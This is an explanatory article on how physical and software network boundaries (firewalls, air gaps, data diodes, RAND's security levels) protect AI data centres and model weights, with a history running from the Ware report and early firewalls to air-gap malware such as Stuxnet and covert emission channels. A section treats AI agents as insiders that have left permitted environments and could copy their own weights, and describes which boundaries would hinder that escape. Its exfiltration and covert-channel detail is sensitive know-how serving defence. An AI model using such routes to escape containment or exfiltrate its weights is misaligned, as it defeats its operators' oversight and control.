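# Physical and software network boundaries in the protection of AI data centres

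## Network boundaries in an AI data centre and who they must stop

An AI data centre houses computers with specialised chips (accelerators) that train AI models and run them for users. Its network boundaries determine which data can pass between those computers and the outside world, and between different customers' work inside the building. A few boundaries are physical, such as the absence of a cable between two networks. Most are now software, such as filtering rules in a cloud provider's settings, virtual machines, and checks on users' credentials.

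This raises the question of whether physical measures still add protection, and against whom. Provisionally, they help when they keep working after an attacker has taken over the software, but add little when the attack uses a connection that has to stay open.

Much of the concern is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also uses an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. For the largest models, exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected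 system) means moving terabytes, which takes time and can attract notice. A model's design is far smaller, and an engineer can simply remember it, so a boundary that slows bulk data transfers protects weights much better than designs.

### Firewalls, virtual machines, air gaps and diodes

A firewall is a filter that allows or drops network traffic according to rules. A simple set of rules might allow encrypted web connections to one public server and drop everything else. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a firewall as a gateway between networks that restricts traffic to and from the network "inside" it. The filter can run on a dedicated device, on the computer it protects, or as a cloud service.

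A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Two customers can then share a processor and its memory, and the hypervisor, with the processor's support, keeps each from reading the other's data.

An air gap separates two systems if they have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is not automatic, so that "data is transferred through the interface only manually, under human control". A person can therefore carry a drive from one system to the other without breaching the air gap. This definition appears in NIST's glossary, and CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, reproduces it from a glossary for national security systems. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a radio link counts as a physical connection. One participant in a discussion among the companies that issue and check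 web certificates suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the first condition, and Josefowitz (2022) replied in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. In the usual optical design, one end of a fibre has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. The ISA, a professional society for industrial automation, stresses that a diode, unlike a firewall, cannot be reprogrammed to carry data both ways.

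### What has to keep working

The box that buyers often call a "hardware firewall" is still a computer running a filtering program on an operating system. It fails when the program has a flaw or an administrator writes a bad rule. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* describes firewalls as software on commercial operating systems. The company sells diodes and has an interest in contrasting them with firewalls, but the description fits ordinary firewalls. Putting the filter on a separate box does help, because an attacker who takes over a server behind it does not automatically control the filter.

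Network boundaries are more usefully classified by what must keep working for them to hold than by whether they run on separate hardware. A software boundary holds only while its code and configuration work as intended. A physical boundary holds whatever the software does, because the hardware provides no path, no return path or only a slow path. A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that can enforce filtering rules, therefore maintains a software boundary even though it is separate hardware.

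| Boundary | Who can change it | What it can inspect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering rule on a server or in a cloud | Administrators of the server or cloud account, and anyone who steals their access | Addresses and ports; in some products, content | A wrong rule, a flaw in the filter or a stolen password lets traffic through, often unnoticed |
| The same rule on a DPU | Whoever controls the card and the system that sends it rules | The same | A flaw in the card's software, or a takeover of the system that manages it |
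| One-way link | Someone who can reach the equipment | Nothing by itself; software at either end does the checking | Harmful or secret data travels in the permitted direction, or someone adds a second link |
| Missing cable | Someone who can reach the equipment | Nothing | A person carries data across, or connects a cable or radio |

The table shows a trade-off between selective filtering and resistance to subversion. A filter needs software to tell a customer's answer from a stolen file, and an attacker can subvert that software. Leaving out the cable avoids this risk but blocks the answer as well as the file. A diode pointed inwards lets an operator import data while preventing any from leaving, whereas one pointed outwards blocks incoming commands but still lets a thief who is already inside send data out.

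### One request, from a user to an accelerator and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the browser encrypts it and sends it over the internet to the provider's public address. A firewall rule there lets it in because it is ordinary web traffic. The question is now in the access zone, which *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, distinguishes from the zones for computing, storage and management.

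A user's request reaches an AI gateway, a program that presents one interface to outside applications. The gateway or a separate service checks who the user is. The gateway can also limit how many requests the user makes, count tokens, screen the text for forbidden or sensitive content, and choose a server to handle the request. Logs record the exchange.

The request passes from the gateway into the computing zone, usually through further filtering rules. Engineers call traffic between the data centre and the outside north-south traffic, and traffic among the machines inside east-west traffic. A large model generates a lot of east-west traffic because its weights may be spread across many accelerators, which exchange data continuously over special links within a rack and a fast network between racks. A zero-trust design checks the identity and permissions behind every request, even when it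 comes from a machine inside. Without these checks, an attacker who has taken over one server may be able to access others.

On the chosen server, the request crosses into a virtual machine or a container (a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one operating system). The program that runs the model passes the text to the accelerator. The weights have already been loaded from storage into the accelerator's memory, and the accelerator reads them repeatedly as it produces the tokens of the answer. The answer then returns through the same layers, with another screening at the gateway, and leaves over the encrypted connection.

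In this ordinary arrangement, every boundary between the user and the weights is software. Each has to let the user's text through, and the reply has to be able to get out. Even if every filter works perfectly, an attacker can collect large numbers of answers and use them to train an imitation of the model, a technique known as distillation. Disconnecting the network cable would prevent this, but it would also shut down the service.

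### The other ways in and out

Operators need routes into the servers that users don't see. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It sits on a separate management network, works independently of the main operating system and can replace the low-level software that starts the server. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including insecure interfaces that give full remote access and a route from the controller into the server itself. A strict firewall on the public side does not stop an attacker who enters through the management network.

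Storage systems receive training data from outside, sometimes in real time, and may send finished models to partners. Special computers transfer these files at high speed, so they offer a better route for stealing terabytes of weights than the chat service does. Even a perfect boundary around the main store would not protect copies kept elsewhere. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group on data centre protection, said in the talk *Security* that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

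Large training runs can also span several sites. Microsoft links data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train one model together, and each link extends the boundary across land that the operator may not guard. People who replace failed parts also cross the boundary, as do the drives and cables they bring. RAND researchers noted that a $180 USB cable on open sale could give its owner full remote control of a device. An air-gapped network still needs some of these visits, because updates and new data must be carried in.

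### Three threats

An outsider who wants to steal the weights has to get in, reach them and move a very large file out. Physical measures can obstruct the first and last steps. An air gap removes the remote connection, and a hardware limit on outgoing data can make the copying take months, even if the attacker controls all the software inside.

A missing cable is a much smaller obstacle to someone with access to the racks, who can bring one. To stop such a person, an operator relies on guards, searches, rules that require two people to be present, and encryption that keeps data unreadable outside the chip. NIST's guide defines an insider as an "entity" with authorised access that uses it in an unapproved way. "Entity" covers a contractor, an employee bribed by a foreign intelligence service, and a program.

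The boundary must also stop AI agents, which are models that run code and use tools. An agent may leave the environment its operators permitted, as happened in several incidents in 2026. It starts inside the boundary and often holds valid credentials. Thiergart argued that developers should treat such systems as a new type of insider. She also thought that no containment could hold a superhuman AI indefinitely, but that strong containment would delay its escape.

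Physical measures work better against an AI agent than against a human insider. An agent cannot plug in a cable, though it might persuade someone to, and however skilled it is at finding software flaws, it cannot send data where the hardware provides no path. To copy its own weights elsewhere, it would have to move as much data as a thief would. A bandwidth limit that makes weight theft impractical could still let an agent attack an outside company's computers without delay, because the commands may amount to a few kilobytes.

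### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these threats comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from backgrounds including government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind an operation. Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in the categories below. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can probably withstand those attackers, though for SL5 RAND claimed only that this was plausible.

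The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards the weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example through a bad configuration or a forgotten copy
- techniques specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, including digital access to air-gapped networks
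- physical access, from hidden devices to armed break-ins
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic defences. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore them and still be vulnerable to a state. The scores are rounded summaries of the experts' opinions, which differed most on the strongest attackers, about whom there is little public evidence.

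| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures that bear on boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial network security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted traffic; weights kept on servers only |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A narrow software interface to the weights; two independent security layers |
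| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate; specialised hardware at external interfaces; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; most communication disabled in hardware; eight layers |

Confidential computing processes data in an encrypted, hardware-isolated environment designed to stop the machine's operator from reading it. It is part of a change of approach at SL4, where RAND stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Up to SL3, most of the network measures are software. The scheme therefore uses physical boundaries mainly against states, though SL3 already requires locked rooms and searches for unauthorised devices to guard against a disgruntled employee.

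The experts disagreed about whether this was the right place for the change. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

The terms have remained in use since that assessment. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on SL5 for a workshop on AI data centre security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable attacker as having about 1,000 people, years to spend and up to $1 billion. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but said that nobody had stated this publicly.

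Even at SL5, RAND exempted weights in production use (the copies used to answer customers) from its isolated network. It called for more research on protecting these copies and suggested special-purpose devices that would hold the weights and expose only the narrow interface needed to run the model.

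## Separate machines and the first firewalls, 1960s to 2004

In the 1960s, the military faced a conflict between isolating computers and sharing them. On most computers of the time, an operator loaded a batch of jobs, the machine ran them one after another, and staff could then clear its memory and lock the tapes away. Security mostly meant keeping the whole computer in a guarded room. Time-sharing computers were harder to secure because they switched rapidly between people at different terminals, some of them far away, and held several users' programs and data in memory at once. They made better use of expensive equipment, but only the operating system and a few memory-protection circuits separated one user's secrets from another user's program.

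### Mixing secrets on one machine

US defence directives still prohibited these shared systems when ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised a task force on their security in 1967. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) is usually called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware of RAND. It concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an open system, which also serves uncleared people at unguarded terminals.

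The task force thought software safeguards alone were not enough. Operating systems were too large to test under every combination of circumstances, and a programmer could leave a hidden entry point, or trap door, in one. The task force still asked the department to relax its ban so that military centres and contractors could gain experience with shared machines.

Two years later, a panel working for the US Air Force examined the open system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, argued that a barrier around a computer and its users fails if a user is hostile, because that user has a legitimate account and can write programs that attack the operating system from within. He criticised the Ware report, which he thought might even have done harm by listing criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for security.

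The evidence came from "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break into them, and no known attempt had failed. Anderson estimated that one person could find and exploit a flaw in almost any existing system within a month, for less than $3,000. Repairing the known flaws would raise that cost only to about $8,000, yet repairing and testing one large system had taken 10 to 15 person-years.

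Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

- no program can tamper with it
- every access goes through it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system shows why existing products fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but stopped enforcing that limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Enforcement therefore depended on 200,000 to 300,000 instructions of operating system code, far too many to analyse.

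Until it had a better system, the Air Force protected secrets by isolating computers or restricting who could use them. Some units bought separate computers for separate applications. Others ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine. Anderson estimated that these practices made an average system about 40 per cent more expensive and cost the Air Force around $100 million a year.

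Separate machines were still the default in 1983 because nobody could show that a shared one was safe. That year, Rushby and Randell objected in *A Distributed Secure System* that dedicating a machine to one class of secrets also prevents the controlled sharing that organisations want.

### The separation kernel

Anderson had mentioned another possibility, a secure version of what is now called a hypervisor, similar to IBM's VM/370. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, worked out what such a program would have to do to replace separate machines.

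He began with an ideal design in which each user has a private, isolated computer with its own line to a shared file server. Only the file server has to enforce the rules about who may read what, and checking it is manageable because it runs a single program. The users' computers have no wires between them, so they can exchange data only through the file server.

A more realistic example was a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. Its "red" component receives readable data from the computer, and its "black" component sends encrypted data to the network. Data passes between them through an encryption unit, except for packet headers, which travel unencrypted through a bypass. Red's software is too complex to verify and might smuggle other data through the bypass, so a small program called a censor checks that the traffic there looks like headers. Rushby thought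 a fairly simple censor could reduce the rate of smuggling to an acceptable level, though not to zero.

If the components sit in separate boxes, anyone can see which wires connect them. Rushby proposed a separation kernel, a small program that recreates this arrangement on one processor and makes it indistinguishable from separate boxes to the components running on it. A separation kernel has to provide the permitted channels between components but, unlike an ordinary hypervisor, doesn't have to give each one an exact copy of the hardware. Components such as the file server, rather than the kernel, control who may read which file.

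Someone then has to prove that the kernel provides no other channels. With physical boxes, an inspector could cut the permitted wires and check that the boxes were completely isolated. In software, a "wire" is an object, X, that one component writes and another reads. Rushby cuts it by replacing X with two unconnected objects, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader. If the two components are then isolated, X was the only channel between them.

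Proving isolation requires showing that six conditions hold. Suppose two components, RED and BLACK, share a machine. Let R(s) be the state of RED's imaginary private machine when the real machine is in state s, and let B(s) be the corresponding state for BLACK.

1. When the real machine performs an operation for RED and moves from s to t, R(t) is the state that RED's private machine would have reached from R(s) by itself.
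2. The same operation changes nothing for BLACK: B(t) = B(s).
3. If two states look the same to RED, so that R(s) = R(u), then the same activity by one of RED's devices leads from each to states that again look the same to RED.
4. Activity by anyone else's device leaves RED's view unchanged.
5. If R(s) = R(u), RED's devices produce the same output in both states.
6. If R(s) = R(u), the next operation that the machine performs for RED is the same in both states.

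The conditions must also hold with RED and BLACK exchanged. Together, the two sets of conditions mean that once the permitted wires are cut, nothing either one does can affect what is visible to the other.

Rushby had a working example, a British kernel called the Secure User Environment, which occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. Severe restrictions kept it small. It ran a fixed set of programs in fixed areas of memory, and each program ran until its own code released the processor. The kernel also excluded direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor's protection. Fast network cards and accelerators now depend on direct memory access.

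The conditions cover states and outputs but not elapsed time, so a program could signal to another program that had a clock by varying how long it held the processor. This is a covert channel, a way of passing data through something not meant for communication. Rushby and Randell described another, in which a hostile program "taps out" a secret by changing the amount of free disk space.

A separation kernel can replace separate machines as a defence against the attacks that its proof covers, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. It is still a software boundary, but it is small enough for people to examine. In their 1983 design, Rushby and Randell kept untrusted general-purpose computers physically separate, put a small trusted device between each one and the network, and used separation kernels only inside such devices. General-purpose systems built on security kernels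 ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones, and their proofs were less convincing.

### The Morris worm and the AT&T gateway

Early internet users showed little of this caution. Most were researchers who knew each other, and guest accounts were common. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through flaws in a mail program and in a service that gave out information about users. Darmohray's short 2005 history, *firewalls and fairy tales*, describes the worm as the end of blind trust on the network. Administrators began to put controls where their networks met the internet.

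AT&T already had a gateway between its internal network and the internet when the Morris worm spread in 1988. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes this machine, named arpa, which was connected to both networks but did not forward packets (the small units in which networks carry data) between them. Programs on arpa passed on mail and made outside connections for employees. The gateway ran neither of the programs that the worm exploited, and the internal network escaped infection. That network needed the protection, since a sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, around that time found known security holes in more than 300. Cheswick acknowledged that AT&T also had some luck. It had another, unguarded link to the internet, but the few machines at the far end that had a record of it shut down before the worm could cross.

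He called the arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". Its replacement used two machines, to protect the internal network even if an attacker took over the outer one. The outer machine could connect only to the inner one, over a private link, and the inner machine offered it three services: mail delivery to approved computers, logging, and logins. To log in, a user had to encrypt a random number with a calculator-sized device costing about $50. Even an intruder who replaced the outer machine's entire operating system could attack only those three services.

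This protection slowed file transfers, which ran at 60 to 90 kilobits per second on the outer machine but only 9 to 16 when they passed through the inner one. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, also ran a guarded gateway. Its two machines, Gatekeeper and Gate, refused network logins from outside the private network and recorded every attempt.

### Packet filters and a worked example

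Most organisations chose the cheaper option of filtering packets with a router they already had. A router forwards packets between networks, and it can be set to drop some of them. This kind of packet filter checks each packet's addresses, protocol and port numbers. A port number indicates which program should receive the packet. By convention, mail servers use port 25, web servers port 80 and the remote-login service Telnet port 23, while a computer uses a port numbered 1024 or above for its own end of an outgoing connection.

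Suppose a company wants to receive mail at one machine and let its employees browse the web. Its filter applies the first rule that fits:

| Rule | Direction | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | Any outside machine | Mail gateway, port 25 | Allow |
| 2 | Out | Mail gateway, port 25 | Any outside machine | Allow |
| 3 | Out | Any inside machine, port 1024 or above | Any outside machine, port 80 | Allow |
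| 4 | In | Any outside machine, port 80 | Any inside machine, port 1024 or above, if the ACK flag is on | Allow |
| 5 | Either | Anything else | Anything else | Drop |

Rule 4 is meant to admit replies, such as web pages, and keep out new connections. It relies on the ACK (acknowledgement) flag, which appears on every packet of a connection except the first. The filter is stateless, which means it checks each packet alone and keeps no record of earlier ones. A stateful firewall doesn't need rule 4 because it keeps a table of open connections. When an employee's computer requests a page under rule 3, the firewall records both addresses and both ports, then admits only incoming packets that match.

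Three packets now arrive from outside:

| Packet | Stateless filter | Stateful firewall |
|---|---|---|
| A. A request to open a Telnet connection to an employee's computer, port 23 | Drops it under rule 5 | Drops it |
| B. A web page from port 80 of a server that the employee has just contacted, to port 40312, ACK on | Allows it under rule 4 | Allows it, because it matches a recorded connection |
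| C. A forged "reply" from port 80 of an attacker's machine that nobody has contacted, to port 40312, ACK on | Allows it under rule 4 | Drops it, because no recorded connection matches |

The employee's computer answers packet C with an error message. Rule 3 lets the message out, so the attacker learns that the computer exists. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) mentions forged ACK packets as a tool for this "stealth scanning".

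Filters that ignored the ACK flag were weaker still, because a request to open a connection could enter through the high-numbered ports. Darmohray describes a university administrator who blocked incoming Telnet, but students moved it to ports above 1024 and the filter let their traffic through. UDP, a simpler protocol without connections, has no ACK flag, so a stateful firewall records outgoing requests and admits the replies to them.

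Keeping a record of connections does not help when the harmful connection starts inside the network. A program that has infected an employee's computer can contact its author's web server under rule 3, and the firewall will record the connection as legitimate. Cheswick saw the same weakness in arpa. If the worm had infected that machine, it could have reached an internal machine over the permitted mail connection and then made that machine connect back, which was also permitted.

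### Proxies and disputed firsts

AT&T's gateway was an application proxy, a different type of firewall. A proxy accepts a connection from one side, opens a second connection to the other side and passes the contents between them, so it can check the user's identity and the contents of the traffic. Critics of packet filters preferred proxies because a port number shows only which service the traffic is supposed to use.

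But proxies took more work, because someone had to write and test one for each protocol, and in the late 1990s new protocols appeared faster than vendors could write proxies for them. SOCKS, made public in 1992, handled connections without users noticing but needed special software on every computer. The TIS Firewall Toolkit, which grew out of a project to connect the White House to the internet, didn't need that software, but its users had to log in to the proxy before connecting to their destination. By 2005, according to Darmohray, most commercial firewalls combined filtering with proxies, and much of the "new" technology was marketing.

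Histories of the firewall disagree about who was first. *The evolution of network security* (2024), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, credits Digital with the first firewall, a packet filter of the late 1980s, and says application proxies emerged in the mid-1990s. That second date is too late, because an April 1990 draft of Cheswick's paper describes a working application gateway that had already withstood the 1988 worm. APNIC also calls Check Point's FireWall-1 the first commercial stateful firewall and dates it to 1993. Darmohray also credits Check Point with introducing the technique, but gives no year.

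### The case against the perimeter

The design of all these firewalls relied on the assumptions that a network had one entrance, or a few known ones, and that everyone inside could be trusted. *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, by Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, explains that the second assumption was made because a firewall cannot filter traffic it doesn't see. Two machines inside the network can attack each other without any packets reaching the firewall. In their view, the model had worked well for small and medium-sized networks.

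By 1999, Bellovin, who had helped connect AT&T's original gateway, thought the assumptions behind firewalls were failing. Companies were giving business partners access to their internal networks. Employees worked from home on computers also connected directly to the internet. Encryption hid the contents of traffic from the firewall, which generally lacked the keys.

Bellovin proposed keeping the rules central but enforcing them on each computer. An administrator writes one policy, management software distributes it, and every machine then accepts or rejects packets according to it. The machines identify each other by cryptographic certificates, so their location does not matter. For example, any machine behind an ordinary firewall can connect to port 25, the mail port, on any other inside machine. In Bellovin's design, most machines accept mail connections only from the mail gateway's certificate,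 so an attacker who has taken over some other internal computer cannot exploit a flaw in their mail software. The design also protects a laptop at home and removes the central firewall as a bottleneck that can cut off the whole company when it fails.

When a filter runs on the computer it protects, an attacker who takes over that computer can switch the filter off, although the other machines still have theirs. Bellovin acknowledged that, without tamper-resistant hardware, software checks on a machine's configuration could help against accidents and less determined abuse but could not guarantee protection.

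He did not want to abolish firewalls either. Nine of the 13 security advisories that CERT, an American incident-response centre, issued in 1998 concerned buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite memory. Encryption does not stop attackers from exploiting these errors, but a firewall can keep hostile connections away from the faulty program. A single chokepoint is also easier to configure and watch, because administrators can protect thousands of badly maintained machines with a few rules on a few devices and see attempted break-ins in one log. With distributed enforcement, every computer has to detect probes and report them to a central system that can piece them together. One interviewee told Computerworld that perimeter firewalls did not protect against insiders, but that distributed firewalls should not replace them.

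A chokepoint protects a network best when traffic has no other way in, which even AT&T found hard to guarantee. It also concentrates risk, since a flaw in the firewall can expose everything behind it. In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs formed the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell, to argue that companies should plan for the perimeter to disappear. They called this "de-perimeterisation" and wanted protection to move closer to individual computers and data, an idea that zero trust later developed.

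## How air gaps failed and what data diodes added, 2008 to 2025

While companies debated the future of the firewall, armed forces and industrial plants protected their most sensitive networks by keeping them off the internet. The Pentagon trusted this separation. According to CHDS, a US homeland security centre, William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, said that before 2008 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

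An operator may want an air gap to keep an attacker's code out, keep secrets in, and stop an attacker from controlling code that has already got in. One of these protections can fail while the others hold. For example, a program that arrives on a drive but cannot send anything back has crossed the gap without stealing any secrets.

### Agent.btz, 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, noticed that a program on a classified military network was trying to contact a computer outside it. They found the program, Agent.btz, on one network for secret material and another for top-secret material. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reported that it entered on a thumb drive, copied itself to the computer and then to any other drive plugged into it.

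Accounts of the first infection differ. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010) wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Slides by the researcher Mordechai Guri (2018) add that the drive had been lying in a car park. Officials told Nakashima that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan had probably used a drive in a computer at an internet café and then in a classified one. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the original.

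If the café story is right, nobody had to target the classified network to infect it. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated as a very low risk. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, quoted officers from the clean-up who were unsure that a government was behind the infection. Lynn told him that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but would not give the evidence.

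Officials also told Nakashima that they had no evidence that Agent.btz had reached its controllers or delivered any secrets to them. The worm needed instructions on which files to take and how to send them, but according to Shachtman, the classified networks had only minimal connections to the public internet. They were therefore not perfectly air-gapped, but the lack of an easy way out probably limited the damage. The NSA also wrote a program that recognised the worm's requests for instructions and replied with an order to shut down.

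Cleaning the networks still took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the military's network and still had no answer more than a month later. From November 2008 to February 2010 the Pentagon banned thumb drives, over the objections of officers who used them to collect combat imagery and share reports. These measures did not stop an insider from later sending a huge volume of documents from a classified network to WikiLeaks. The government charged an Army intelligence analyst with the leak.

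### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a sabotage program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered the code on the plant's industrial controllers, small computers that operate valves and motors, to make them damage the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions that travelled in different ways.

The early version of Stuxnet spread inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* explains that it infected any such project archive on a removable drive, so it spread when people shared their work. The later version could also run automatically from a drive, by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, and could spread across local networks. The computers that program controllers often have no network connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) suggests that a removable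 drive carried Stuxnet on the last step to them, but describes its reconstruction of the attack as speculation.

Langner thinks the attackers got in through contractors, whose laptops and drives were less well protected than the plant. The contractors had legitimate access, and sooner or later they carried these devices inside and connected them to the plant's most critical systems, without knowing that the devices were infected.

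The attackers could not count on sending commands to the isolated machines, so they built every function needed for the sabotage into the program. Infected computers on the same local network passed updates to each other. The early version waited for a particular combination of conditions in the plant, then closed valves to raise the gas pressure while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the operators. The later version attacked about once a month. In one attack it raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes.

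This independence also meant that the attackers could not stop Stuxnet, which had no function for removing its code from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked traffic to the servers the attackers used to monitor and modify the campaign, but the sabotage code kept running without them. An air gap that prevents remote control therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can plan the whole operation in advance.

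Infected computers with internet access sent their addresses and some configuration details to the attackers. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner attributed the spread to contractors, who carried Stuxnet to their other clients, and to remote connections between trusted networks. He rejected the popular story that a programming error had let Stuxnet spread from a controller to an engineer's laptop. He said this was technically impossible, because infected controllers contained only the sabotage code and not the part that copies itself.

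### Espionage by USB drive

Malware can sabotage an isolated computer without sending anything back, but espionage requires getting data out. ProjectSauron, an espionage tool that had gone undetected for five years, did this with specially prepared USB drives. *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) relays an account that each drive looked like an approved device but contained several hundred megabytes of space that Windows could not see, where the tool stored files from isolated computers. Moving a terabyte at 500 megabytes a trip would take 2,000 trips, but that limit came from the size of the hidden area, and an ordinary portable drive can now hold a terabyte or more.

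ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) shows that the method still worked years after Agent.btz. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that a group it calls GoldenJackal had targeted isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. SecuriTricks' *Mind the (air) gap* (2024), a summary of ESET's findings, lists one tool that delivered programs on USB drives and another that collected files and sent them out. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports at least three successful thefts. Nobody has firmly established who runs the group, although SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* reports small overlaps with Turla, a group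 linked to Russia.

| Case | What crossed the gap | Kept attackers' code out? | Kept data in? | Stopped remote steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | A worm, inwards on thumb drives | No | Yes, as far as officials know | Yes, as far as officials know |
| Stuxnet | Sabotage code, inwards on contractors' laptops and drives | No | No known theft from the isolated controllers | Largely, but the code did not need steering |
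| ProjectSauron | Code inwards; stolen files outwards in hidden space on drives | No | No | Unclear |
| GoldenJackal | Programs inwards and stolen files outwards, on drives | No | No | Only in part, since new programs could arrive whenever someone carried a drive across |

ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks, some of them built 15 years apart. All 17 attacked Windows, used USB drives to cross the gap and were designed for espionage, although at least one could also carry out sabotage. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive.

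In most of the 17, the attacker first infected a computer with an internet connection, often by email. When someone plugged a drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When the drive reached the isolated network, the malware ran, collected files and hid them on the drive. Once the drive came back to the connected computer, that computer sent the files to the attacker. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, which suggests that someone on site prepared and collected the drives.

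In some cases the code started only when a user opened a decoy document or ran an infected program. Schneier reported in *Ramsay Malware* that Ramsay, malware from 2019 and 2020, attached itself to every program it found on removable drives. Researchers believe this is how it reached isolated machines.

About half of the 17 could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance which files to steal. The others could receive commands, but most accepted only a few, such as one to copy files whose names matched a pattern.

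The survey has two biases. ESET counted only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap, so it left out employees who copy files by hand. The survey also depends on what security companies can detect, and their products cannot report back from a computer with no connection. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from leaked documents. The absence of attacks on other operating systems is therefore weak reassurance for AI data centres, whose servers mostly run Linux.

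### Covert channels without a drive

Researchers have also shown that data can cross an air gap without a drive. A computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and a program can vary these to send data to a nearby receiver. Guri, of Ben-Gurion University, has published many of these experiments with colleagues. The researchers assume, as Guri states in his slides, that the attacker already has a foothold in the isolated network, and test only whether data can get out.

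The table gives the highest rates from five experiments that the group published between 2014 and 2018. All five require the attacker's program on the isolated computer, as well as the receiver listed.

| Experiment | Channel | Highest measured rate | Range | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | A second infected computer beside the first |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 metres | A phone or other microphone in the room |
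| AirHopper | Radio waves from the display | 480 bits per second | 7 metres | A phone with an FM radio receiver |
| PowerHammer | Changes in power consumption | 1,000 bits per second | Contact with the cable that feeds the computer | A probe on that cable |
| LED-it-GO | The hard drive's activity light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight; varies with the receiver | A fast light sensor with a view of the light |

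A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 4,000 bits per second, the hard drive's light would need about 63 years to transmit it. Fan noise, at 900 bits per hour, would take about a million years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 0.064 seconds by light and 17 minutes by fan noise. Error correction would lengthen all these times.

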